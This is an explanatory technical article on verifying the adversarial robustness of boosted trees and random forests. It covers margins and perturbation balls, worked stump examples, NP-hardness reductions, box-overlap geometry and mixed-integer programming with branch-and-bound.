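# Robustness verification of boosted trees and random forests: exact methods, bounds and the limits of scale

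## What does it mean to verify that a tree ensemble is robust?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. The two main kinds are boosted trees, which add up the trees' scores, and random forests, which average the trees' outputs or count them as votes. Robustness verification means proving that no small change to a given input can change the ensemble's prediction. Testing a million changed inputs without finding a failure does not prove this, because an untested input could still change the prediction.

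Tree ensembles do much of the everyday prediction on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as loan applications, patient records or network connection logs. Neural networks have caught up on such data but have not replaced them. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained foundation model on 3,030 tabular datasets and found no overall winner. Trees remain prominent in health care and finance, according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025). Robustness is most pressing in security, where attackers have a motive to look for a small change that flips the prediction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists malware, phishing and online fraud detection among the uses of tree ensembles.

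### Trees, forests and boosted sums

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature (one column of the table) with a fixed threshold, and the input goes left or right depending on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class or a score. A tree with only one test is called a decision stump.

Because every test concerns one feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature. For example, if the path to a leaf requires "x1 < 0.6" and "x2 ≥ 0.3", its leaf box contains every input whose first feature is below 0.6 and whose second is at least 0.3. Features that the path never tests keep their full range. The leaf boxes of one tree cover all possible inputs without overlapping.

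Boosting grows trees in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the ensemble computes

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x)

and predicts the sign of F. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random sample of the data and with a random choice of features at each split. In the original design every tree then votes for a class. The popular software library scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities instead.

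These differences mostly don't matter for verification. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, write all these models with one formula, in which a class's score is a weighted sum of the trees' contributions. With two classes, the conversion replaces each leaf's positive-class probability p with the score 2p − 1. The average probability then exceeds one half exactly when the trees' scores sum to more than zero.

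### The margin, the perturbation ball and r*

The margin of an input x with true label y is y·F(x), the ensemble's output multiplied by the label. It is positive when the prediction is correct. The perturbation ball around x contains every input within distance ε of it. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses four norms to measure distance. The l0 norm counts the features that change, the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the l2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the l∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. Most research on verifying trees uses l∞. Under that norm each feature may move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the ball is a box, and its overlap with a leaf's box is easy to compute.

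The l∞ ball is also a crude model of an attacker, because it lets every feature change by the same amount in either direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that a spammer can buy a new domain name for less than it costs to rent a new server, and that removing a signature from a piece of malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. A proof over a ball that doesn't match the attacker's abilities is still valid, but it may have little bearing on what that attacker can do.

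With the ball fixed, verification has a yes/no form: does the ball contain an input x′ that the ensemble puts in a different class from x? The other form asks for a distance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, define the minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, as the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that the class of x + δ differs from the class of x.

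A larger ball contains every smaller one, so as ε grows the yes/no answer switches from "no" to "yes" only once. Binary search can therefore locate r* by repeatedly asking the question at the middle of the remaining range and keeping the half that contains the switch. Because each question halves the range, Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat the two forms as about equally hard in theory. Gerlach and colleagues note that, in practice, answering the question at a fixed ε can be much easier than finding the minimum. Many applications need only that one answer.

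There is a wrinkle about the label. A model that always predicts the same class never changes its prediction, and it is useless. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, accordingly separate stability (the prediction stays the same throughout the ball) from robustness (it stays the same and is correct). In terms of the margin, robustness is a single condition. Define the worst margin as

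G(x, y) = min y·F(x′) over all x′ in the perturbation ball.

The input is robust when G is positive. The robust test error is the share of test inputs that the ensemble misclassifies, either as given or after some change within the ball.

### An ensemble small enough to check by hand

Consider an ensemble of three stumps over two features that range from 0 to 1.

- Stump A gives −1 if x1 ≥ 0.6, otherwise +1.
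- Stump B gives −1 if x1 < 0.4, otherwise +1.
- Stump C gives −0.5 if x2 ≥ 0.9, otherwise +0.5.

The input is x1 = x2 = 0.5, with label +1, and ε = 0.2 in the l∞ norm, so each feature can take any value from 0.3 to 0.7. The stumps' scores add up to 2.5 at the input itself, so the prediction is correct with a margin of 2.5.

The ball contains infinitely many points, but only finitely many regions need to be checked. Khouna and colleagues observe that changing a feature's value without crossing a threshold keeps the input on the same path in every tree. The thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 divide x1 into three intervals, and the threshold 0.9 divides x2 into two, so there are six regions to check.

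| x1 | x2 | A | B | C | Margin | l∞ distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | below 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | just over 0.1 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | below 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 or more | below 0.9 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| below 0.4 | 0.9 or more | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.9 or more | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.9 or more | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

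Only the first three regions overlap the ball, since x2 cannot get past 0.7. The smallest margin in those regions, and therefore in the ball, is 0.5, so the input is robust. An attacker can flip stump A by raising x1 or stump B by lowering it, but no value of x1 flips both. Calzavara and colleagues give a similar example with three trees, where two trees fail individually but the majority vote survives because the two attacks require opposite changes.

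The table also gives r* = 0.4, because the margin is negative in two regions, both at distance 0.4. The point x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.9 attains this distance. Binary search converges to the same value more slowly. No feature can move by more than 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 the answer is "yes". The answer is then "no" at 0.25 and 0.375, and "yes" at 0.4375 and 0.40625. After these four questions, r* is known to be above 0.375 and at most 0.40625.

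The first row has a distance of "just over 0.1" because the region excludes its edge at x1 = 0.4, so x1 has to drop below 0.4 and there is no smallest step that gets it there. The minimum in the definition of r* is therefore strictly an infimum, a bound that no point need reach. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this in their software with a guard value of 0.0001.

The size of the minimal change depends on the norm. Every successful attack on this input has to move both features, by about 0.1 and by 0.4, so the minimum is 2 in l0, 0.5 in l1 and about 0.41 in l2. Replacing the scores with votes of +1 and −1 does not change the prediction in any of the six regions.

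Listing every region works here because there are only six. An ensemble with ten thresholds on each of twenty features has 11²⁰ regions, or more than 10²⁰. A given ball meets only some of them, but the general problem is still NP-hard. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, caution that NP-hardness means only that no algorithm is fast on every case (unless P = NP), so the cases that arise in practice may still be solvable quickly.

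### Attacks and verifiers

An attack searches for a changed input that the ensemble gets wrong. If it finds one at distance d, then d is an upper bound on r*. In the three-stump example, an attack that returns x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.95 shows that r* ≤ 0.45, a valid bound that is slightly above the true value.

A failed attack gives no bound on robustness. An attack that changes only one feature at a time, always starting from the original input, would never break the example at any ε, although changing both features by 0.4 does. The same happens with real models. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked an ensemble of 200 boosted trees that detects phishing web addresses. They measured robustness as accuracy averaged over permitted changes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The score was 0.980 under ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes by changing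 features slightly, and this was almost the same as the accuracy without an attack. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the harmful ones, it was 0.362. A tree ensemble's output is flat inside each region, so a tiny change usually produces no slope for ZOO to follow. Giving ZOO more queries did not change the boosted trees' score.

A verifier returns either r* itself or a lower bound on it, called a certified radius, whereas a successful attack gives an upper bound. Vidal and Ferry make a similar distinction for fairness audits, between finding a witness of a violation and proving that no witness exists. Some programs do both. For example, the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues is an attack because it searches for the nearest evading input. But if the solver proves that the program has no solution, no evading input exists, so the program also serves as a verifier.

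A verifier is sound if it never labels a non-robust input robust. It is complete, or exact, if it is sound and, given enough time, also proves every robust input robust. In the example, a sound but incomplete verifier might establish only that r* ≥ 0.15, which is true but leaves the question at ε = 0.2 open. An exact solver that hits its time limit also leaves the input undecided. Binary search still works when some answers are undecided, because the largest ε at which the verifier answered "no" is a certified radius.

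Bounds on the worst margin G carry over to the quantities that people report and train on. A training loss L, such as the exponential loss exp(−y·F(x)), falls as the margin rises, so the largest loss in the ball occurs where the margin is smallest. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use this to write

max L(y·F(x′)) = L(min y·F(x′)) = L(G(x, y)),

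where x′ ranges over the ball. The left-hand side is the robust loss. A lower bound on the worst margin is therefore also an upper bound on the robust loss once it goes through L. And counting every test input whose lower bound is not positive as a failure gives an upper bound on the robust test error. Attacks give lower bounds on that error, since they count only the failures they happen to find. In the example, the exponential loss is about 0.08 at the input and 0.61 at the worst point of the ball. A verifier that could show only G ≥ −1 would put the robust loss at no more than 2.72 and would have to leave a robust input unproved.

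### How easily do ordinary ensembles fail?

The best-known evidence that normal training produces fragile ensembles comes from Kantchelian and colleagues, who trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified 0.25% and 0.20% of the test images, which made them as accurate as the neural network and more accurate than the linear models. But on 100 images that all the models classified correctly, the two tree ensembles needed the smallest changes to flip their predictions under all four norms. The comparison is not quite even, because the distances for the trees are exact, while those for the neural network and one other model come from attacks and are only upper bounds. However, the distances for the linear models and a model built from many linear pieces are also exact, and they were larger than those for the trees.

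Gerlach and colleagues looked for the ε at which about 10% of the inputs that a normally trained random forest classifies correctly become vulnerable. On three of the four datasets whose results they plot, that ε shrank as the trees got deeper. They took this as a sign that deeper trees are easier to fool when trained normally.

By contrast, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained a random forest and a boosted ensemble in the ordinary way to detect attacks in network traffic, then ran an exact search for evasions. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, those a sender of traffic can influence, enough to roughly double a typical feature (ε = 0.2) or multiply it by five (ε = 0.5). At ε = 0.2, the search certified at least 99.8% of the attack records for the random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, for the boosted trees. At ε = 0.5, the figures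 were 98.8% and 99.3%. Across all runs, the solver found 55 genuine evasions and left 49 records undecided, so these percentages are lower bounds on the share that is robust. If every undecided record were robust, the figures at ε = 0.5 would be 99.3% and 99.7%.

Zaro had not expected the trees to be so robust, and suggests, without having checked, that many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change. That would fit with the digit experiment, where the attacker could change every pixel. It would also mean that fragility depends on both the ensemble and the perturbation ball, so a figure measured with one ball is a poor guide to robustness under another.

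## Why is one tree easy to verify and an ensemble hard?

A single tree's prediction depends only on which leaf the input reaches. The minimal adversarial perturbation r* is therefore the distance to the nearest leaf box with a different label, and a program can find it by checking each leaf once. An ensemble's prediction depends on one leaf from each tree, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees.

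### One tree: find the nearest leaf with another label

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compute the leaf boxes from the root down. The root's box is the whole input space. Each split divides one interval of its box at the threshold, so each child gets one of the two pieces and keeps the other intervals unchanged. At a leaf, the algorithm computes a gap for each feature, which is zero if the input's value lies inside the box's interval and otherwise the distance to the nearer end. The l∞ distance from the input to the box is the largest gap.

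Take a tree with five leaves and the input x1 = x2 = 0.5, which the tree labels +1.

| Leaf | Box | Label | Gap in x1 | Gap in x2 | l∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 < 0.6, x2 < 0.9 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x1 < 0.6, x2 ≥ 0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | x1 ≥ 0.6, x2 ≥ 0.7 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 ≤ x1 < 0.8, x2 < 0.7 | +1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | x1 ≥ 0.8, x2 < 0.7 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

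Leaf 4 is the closest other leaf, but it has the same label as the input's leaf. The nearest leaf labelled −1 is leaf 3, so r* = 0.2.

With n leaves and d features, this takes O(nd) time. A second version by Chen, Zhang and colleagues takes O(n), because it updates the distance at each split as it moves down the tree. A split changes one interval, so only one gap can grow, and the distance to a child's box is the larger of the parent's distance and the new gap. On the path to leaf 3, the distance goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2.

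Other norms are no harder for one tree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, point out that moving each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearer end gives the closest point of the box under any of these norms. The nearest leaf can differ between norms. In the l0 norm, leaves 2 and 5 are nearest because they require changing only one feature, while leaf 3 requires changing two.

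### Several trees: the boxes must all overlap

In the three-stump example, the ball with ε = 0.2 reaches the −1 leaves of both stump A and stump B. Adding those two values to stump C's +0.5 gives −1.5, but no input is in both leaves' boxes, and the true worst margin is 0.5. A combination of leaves is possible only if all their boxes share a point inside the ball.

We can turn the ensemble into one tree and use the easy single-tree algorithm. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* by pasting a copy of the second tree onto every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third onto every leaf of the result, continuing until every tree is included. Each leaf of the final tree corresponds to one combination of leaves from the original trees and stores the ensemble's prediction for it. They describe the construction for majority votes, but it also works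 for sums. The three stumps become a tree with 2³ = 8 leaves. Two of these are empty because they require x1 to be both below 0.4 and at least 0.6, and the other six are the six regions listed earlier.

Pasting together K trees with n leaves each can produce a tree with n^K leaves, which makes the ensemble hard to verify. The table divides a fixed total of 800 leaves among more and more trees.

| Trees | Leaves per tree | Combinations of leaves |
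|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 80 | about 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 8 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A large number of leaf combinations does not prove that verification is hard, because an algorithm may not need to check them all. For example, an ensemble of 400 stumps has 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, but a polynomial-time algorithm can verify it exactly under the l∞ norm. Showing that deeper trees allow no such algorithm requires an argument other than counting combinations.

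### Writing a logic problem as an ensemble

The usual argument that ensembles are hard to verify is a reduction, which shows that a fast verifier would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Kantchelian and colleagues use 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. No algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for all formulas unless P = NP.

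Take this formula with four clauses:

- x1 or x2 or x3
- not x1 or x2 or x3
- x1 or not x2 or x3
- not x1 or not x2 or not x3

The reduction builds an ensemble from it as follows.

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. A clause is false in only one way, so exactly one path through the tree corresponds to a false clause. For the second clause, that path is x1 true, x2 false, x3 false.
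3. The leaf at the end of the false path gets the value −4, which is minus the number of clauses. Every other leaf gets +1.
4. The ensemble adds up the four trees.

If every clause is true, the output is 4. A single false clause lowers it to −4 + 3 = −1, and more false clauses lower it further. With m clauses, the output is m when all are true and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 otherwise. The output is therefore positive for some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

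To make this a question about robustness, start from the input (0, 0, 0). The first clause is false there, so the output is −1. A ball with ε = 1 contains every combination of true and false, and so it contains an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution. Here it does, because raising x3 to 1 makes all four clauses true. (If the starting point already satisfied the formula, there would be nothing left to decide.)

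Shrinking the ball does not help in the worst case. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also counts as all false, and any increase in a coordinate, however small, makes its variable true, so the same argument works for every ε above zero.

Formulas without a solution give robust ensembles. Three variables allow eight different clauses, each false for exactly one of the eight assignments. An ensemble built from all eight clauses outputs −8 + 7 = −1 at every input. Each tree outputs +1 for seven of the eight assignments, so looking at the trees separately would not reveal that the ensemble's prediction cannot change.

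### Trees of depth two are enough

The trees in this proof have depth three because each tests three variables. Wang and colleagues cite Kantchelian and colleagues for hardness from depth two onwards. That claim is true, but it needs a different argument. Using clauses with two variables would not prove hardness, because a fast algorithm can decide whether all such clauses can be true together.

However, it is NP-complete to decide whether at least k of m two-variable clauses can be true at once, a problem called Max-2-SAT. An ensemble can encode it by counting true clauses instead of penalising false ones heavily. Each clause becomes a tree of depth two that outputs 0 on its false path and 1 elsewhere. One extra tree, a single leaf, always outputs −(k − ½). The total is

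F = (number of true clauses) − k + ½,

which is positive exactly when at least k clauses are true. For the four clauses "x1 or x2", "x1 or not x2", "not x1 or x2" and "not x1 or not x2", every assignment makes exactly three true. The output is then 0.5 everywhere for k = 3 and −0.5 everywhere for k = 4.

*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) gives a published proof that uses equally small trees. It encodes the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point has a stump that outputs 1 if the set includes that point and 0 otherwise. Each link has a depth-two tree that outputs more than the total number of points if the set includes neither end, and 0 otherwise. The lowest possible sum of these outputs is the size of the smallest cover.

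Both proofs rely on adding up leaf values. A random forest that counts votes cannot give one leaf a value of −4, but verifying it is still hard, as Ordyniak and colleagues show using trees with at most five nodes (two tests and three leaves). They start from the problem of finding k mutually linked points in a network of N points, coloured with k colours so that linked points never share a colour. A stump for each point votes yes if the input selects that point. For each pair without a link, N identical trees, which act like one tree with weight N, vote no if the input selects both points. Trees with a constant vote set the threshold. Selecting an unlinked pair loses N votes, as many as all the stumps together can contribute, so the majority is yes only when the input selects k mutually linked points.

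### Finding a failure and proving there is none

An adversarial example is easy to check by running it through the ensemble and comparing its predicted class with the original one. NP is the set of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is therefore in NP, and the reductions show that it is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP.

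Proving robustness is the complementary problem. It requires showing that no failure exists, which no single input can demonstrate. Strictly, the search for a failure is NP-complete and proving that there is none is coNP-complete, although papers on tree ensembles often call verification itself NP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then for some ensembles and inputs, robustness holds but has no short proof.

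*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations of predictions, but with yes/no features, two of the questions it treats separately are forms of attack and verification. One is whether changing at most a given number of features can flip the prediction. This is an l0 attack, and it is NP-complete for tree ensembles. The other is whether the prediction stays the same when some features are fixed and the others can take any value. This is verification over a box, and it is coNP-complete for tree ensembles. Both problems take polynomial time for a single tree.

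### Overlapping boxes as a graph

Chen, Zhang and colleagues model the same problem with a graph. Its nodes are the leaves whose boxes meet the perturbation ball, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique contains at most one leaf per tree. In an ensemble of K trees, a clique with K nodes therefore has one leaf from every tree, and these cliques are exactly the combinations of leaves that some input in the ball can reach.

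For the three stumps at ε = 0.2, the graph has five nodes, because the ball does not reach the x2 ≥ 0.9 leaf of stump C. Edges join every pair of leaves from different stumps except the −1 leaves of A and B. This gives three cliques of size three, with margins 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, as before. Finding one such clique is trivial, since the input's own leaves form one, but it is hard to decide whether any has a negative total margin.

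The graph records only which pairs of boxes overlap, but verification needs a point that lies in all K boxes. If the boxes' sides are parallel to the axes, overlap between every pair guarantees such a point. This isn't true for most shapes. For example, each pair of a triangle's sides meets at a corner, but no point lies on all three sides.

With one feature, each box is an interval, and so is the ball. The interval with the largest lower end, L, overlaps each of the others at some point p that is at least L. The other interval starts at or below L and contains p, so it also contains L. L therefore lies in all the intervals. With several features, the same argument gives one value for each feature, and together these values form a point that lies in every box and in the ball.

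The last step works because the l∞ ball is a box, but it can fail in the l1 norm. For example, the leaves "x1 ≥ 0.7" and "x2 ≥ 0.7" are both at distance 0.2 from the input (0.5, 0.5), and their boxes overlap. An l1 ball with ε = 0.3 around that input intersects each box but not their overlap, which is at distance 0.4.

This property also gives a method for small ensembles. Chen, Zhang and colleagues intersect every reachable leaf of the first tree with every reachable leaf of the second, discard the empty intersections, and treat each remaining one as a new box. They then intersect these boxes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on through all K trees. Merging only small groups of trees gives a bound instead of an exact answer.

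### Why few trees or few features make it easier

For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that exact verification takes

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

time. The first term counts the ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The second comes from the geometry. By the argument above, every possible combination of leaves contains a point whose coordinates are all lower ends of boxes. There are at most Kn leaf boxes, so each feature has about Kn candidate values, and d features give about (Kn)^d candidate points. Counting both ends of every box gives the (2Kn)^d in the formula.

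With 100 trees of 8 leaves, n^K is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If there are only two features, the second term is (2 × 100 × 8)² = 1,600², or about 2.6 million. This overestimates the number of regions. The trees have 700 splits in total, and if each feature gets half of them, the thresholds cut the plane into 351² = 123,201 regions. But the second term grows by a factor of 1,600 with each new feature. It is about 10³² at ten features, and from 29 features on it is larger than n^K and no longer helps.

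Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan, in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes*, define the boxicity of a graph as the smallest number of dimensions in which boxes can represent it, with overlaps as edges. They note that finding a largest clique, which is NP-hard in general, takes polynomial time when the boxicity is bounded. The leaf graph of an ensemble has boxicity at most d, because the leaf boxes already represent it in d dimensions.

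Boxicity also limits when all n^K combinations can occur, since every leaf of each tree would have to overlap every leaf of every other tree. *Boxicity and Treewidth* reports Roberts's proof that a graph has boxicity K if it consists of K groups of at least two nodes, with every possible edge between groups and none within them. All the combinations can therefore exist only if there are at least as many features as trees, for example when each tree splits on its own feature. With 100 trees and two features, nearly all of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations are empty.

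For a fixed number of trees, n^K is a polynomial with a large exponent. An algorithm in which K affected only a constant factor, and not the exponent of n, would be much better, but Bassan and colleagues give strong evidence that none exists. They prove that the verification problem is coW[1]-complete in the number of trees, which makes it as hard, in this sense, as showing that an arbitrary graph has no clique of size K. Researchers do not expect either problem to have such an algorithm. The verification problem stays hard even for trees of constant size.

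Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. This advice has practical limits, because even ten trees with 80 leaves each give 10¹⁹ leaf combinations, and ensembles in use often have hundreds of trees. Stumps, the shallowest possible trees, are also an exception under the l∞ norm.

### Trained ensembles need not be worst cases

The reductions use artificial ensembles, in which the leaf values are chosen to encode a formula and the perturbation ball contains points on both sides of every threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues remark that ordinary training may produce ensembles that are easier to verify.

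One reason to expect this is that a small ball may reach few leaves. Suppose that, in an ensemble of 100 trees, it reaches two leaves in each of ten trees and only one leaf in each of the other 90. A verifier then has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check, however large the trees are. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) also notes that robustness verification considers only a small neighbourhood of one example, which greatly reduces its difficulty. Finding the ensemble's largest output over all inputs is the hardest task, measured by the number of possible solutions.

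Yet even that task is often manageable. Mišić optimised ensembles with thousands of features for drug design and found the best value, or came close to it, within two hours. For verification, coming close is enough only if the range of possible values for the worst margin excludes zero.

Verification is hard for ensembles in general, but some families are easier to verify. Ensembles of stumps are easier under the l∞ norm. Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles in which the thresholds of different trees are far enough apart for verification to take polynomial time.

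Running times on trained models do not always rise with the theorem's bound. Chen, Zhang and colleagues timed the exact integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues on boosted trees. On average, it took 0.012 seconds per input for 4 trees trained on breast cancer data, and 68 minutes for 300 trees of depth 8 trained on a physics dataset with 28 features. But it took 23 seconds for 1,000 trees of depth 4 trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s on data with 784 features. If every tree has as many leaves as its depth allows, the bound is about 10¹⁴⁵ for the physics model and 10¹²⁰⁴ for the digit model, even though the digit model took far less time.

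## How does integer programming find the exact answer, and when does it fail to finish?

The running times above for exact answers, from 0.012 seconds to 68 minutes per input, all come from the method of Kantchelian and colleagues, which writes the search for the nearest evading input as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A MILP minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for MILPs already exist, so the new work is in translating the search into this form. According to *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024), this is still the most frequently used way to check the robustness of tree ensembles.

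### Turning a tree into linear constraints

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the translation with a single tree that has two features and four leaves.

- The root tests "x1 < 2".
- If that is true, the test "x1 < 1" leads to leaf 1 (value −2) when true and leaf 2 (value +1) when false.
- If the root test is false, "x2 < 1" leads to leaf 3 (value −1) when true and leaf 4 (value +2) when false.

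The input is x1 = 0, x2 = 3. It reaches leaf 1, so the output is −2, and an evading input has to bring the output to zero or above. (The paper gives leaf 3 the value +1 in one place and −1 in another, but the nearest evading input is the same either way.)

Each distinct test gets a predicate variable, which is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Here p1 stands for "x1 < 1", p2 for "x1 < 2" and p3 for "x2 < 1". The four leaves get leaf variables z1 to z4, each of which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Three kinds of constraint connect the predicate variables to the leaf variables.

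An input with x1 < 1 also has x1 < 2, so p1 ≤ p2. In general, the predicate variables of one feature, sorted by threshold, must satisfy p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ pK. In an ensemble, two trees that contain the same test share its variable, and the ordering rules out pairs of leaves whose boxes do not overlap.

**Leaf consistency.** The active leaf must agree with the tests:

z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 = 1
z1 + z2 = p2
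z1 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − z2
z3 ≤ p3 ≤ 1 − z4

The root test gets an equation because every input passes through it. A lower test gets only inequalities because an input sent down the other branch at the root reaches none of the leaves below that test.

**Misclassification.** The output must change sign:

−2z1 + z2 − z3 + 2z4 ≥ 0

For an ensemble, this sum runs over all the leaves of all the trees.

Suppose p1 = 0 and p2 = 1, which means x1 is at least 1 and below 2. The second line gives z1 + z2 = 1, so z3 and z4 are zero. The third line forces z1 to be zero, which leaves z2 = 1. Whole-number values of the predicate variables always determine the leaf variables in this way. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore let the leaf variables take any value from 0 to 1, so that the solver has fewer whole-number variables to search over.

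### Four norms, one set of constraints

As before, a feature moves only to the nearer end of its new interval, so the cost of the change depends only on the interval. From x1 = 0, the cost is 0 if x1 stays below 1, 1 if it moves to between 1 and 2, and 2 if it goes higher. The expression 2 − p1 − p2 gives these values. The squared costs are 0, 1 and 4, given by 4 − p1 − 3p2. The squares are constants computed before the solver starts, so the l2 version is also linear.

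| Norm | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| l0 | 1 − p1 + p3 |
| l1 | 2 − p1 − p2 + 2p3 |
| l2, squared | 4 − p1 − 3p2 + 4p3 |
| l∞ | b, where b ≥ 2 − p1 − p2 and b ≥ 2p3 |

For l∞, the program adds a continuous variable b that must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

Three predicate variables have eight settings, and the ordering constraint excludes two of them. The distances below omit the tiny extra step an input needs to get below a threshold.

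| p1 | p2 | p3 | Leaf | Output | l0 | l1 | l2, squared | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Three settings satisfy the misclassification constraint. The third row requires the smallest change to the input, with x1 rising from 0 to 1 and x2 staying at 3, so the minimal distance is 1 in the l1, l2 and l∞ norms. The minimal l0 distance is also 1, but there leaf 4 ties with leaf 2, because raising x1 to 2 still changes only one feature.

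The program can also include other linear constraints on what counts as a valid input. For example, tabular data often encode a category as K yes/no features, exactly one of which is 1. If the predicate variable for each feature means "this feature is below 0.5", the K variables must add up to K − 1. Without that constraint, the solver could return an input that belongs to two categories. The objective can change too, and Chen, Wang and colleagues replace the distance with the attacker's total cost of changing the features.

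### A small program with a long search

The integer program grows roughly in proportion to the ensemble. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each needs 64,000 leaf variables, at most 63,000 predicate variables and roughly two constraints per test, plus the ordering constraints. The program is hard to solve because the predicate variables have so many possible settings. In this example there are up to 2⁶³⁰⁰⁰ before the ordering constraints rule any out, and doubling the number of trees squares that figure.

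Solvers use branch-and-bound to avoid listing every setting. They first let each predicate variable take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. The result, called the linear relaxation, is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. Every whole-number solution is still allowed, so the relaxed minimum is never larger than the true one.

For the example tree under l∞, the relaxed minimum is 4/7, or about 0.57. At this minimum, p1 = p2 = 5/7 and p3 = 0, with 3/7 of the input in leaf 1, 2/7 in leaf 2 and 2/7 in leaf 4. A real input falls in only one leaf, so the solver picks a fractional variable, such as p1, and splits the problem in two.

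- With p1 = 1, the ordering forces p2 = 1, the input is in leaf 1, and the output is −2. This branch has no solution.
- With p1 = 0, the distance is at least 1, and the smallest relaxed solution has p2 = 1 and z2 = 1. Its predicate variables are all whole numbers, so it describes a real evading input at distance 1.

No branch is left, so r* = 1.

On a large ensemble the solver keeps splitting. It can discard a branch when the relaxation has no solution there, or when the relaxed distance is no smaller than the distance of the best evading input found so far. Even if the solver finds the nearest evading input in the first minute, it can't certify that input as the nearest until it has discarded every open branch. In the worst case the number of branches doubles with each predicate variable. A loose relaxation keeps more branches open. For example, a branch with a relaxed distance of 0.57 stays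 open when the best evading input found so far is at distance 1.

Stopping the solver early still gives two valid bounds. The distance to the closest evading input found so far is an upper bound on r*, and the smallest relaxed distance among the open branches is a lower bound, which serves as a certified radius.

### A model that a day did not solve

The solver Kantchelian and colleagues used could handle their ordinary boosted model of 2s and 6s, which has 1,000 trees of depth 4. They then trained a hardened model of 1,000 trees of depth 6, adding fresh evading images to the training data in each round of boosting. On this model, the search was still opening new branches after a day on a six-core machine. They instead gave the solver a starting solution from a fast approximate attack and recorded the best evading image it had after an hour.

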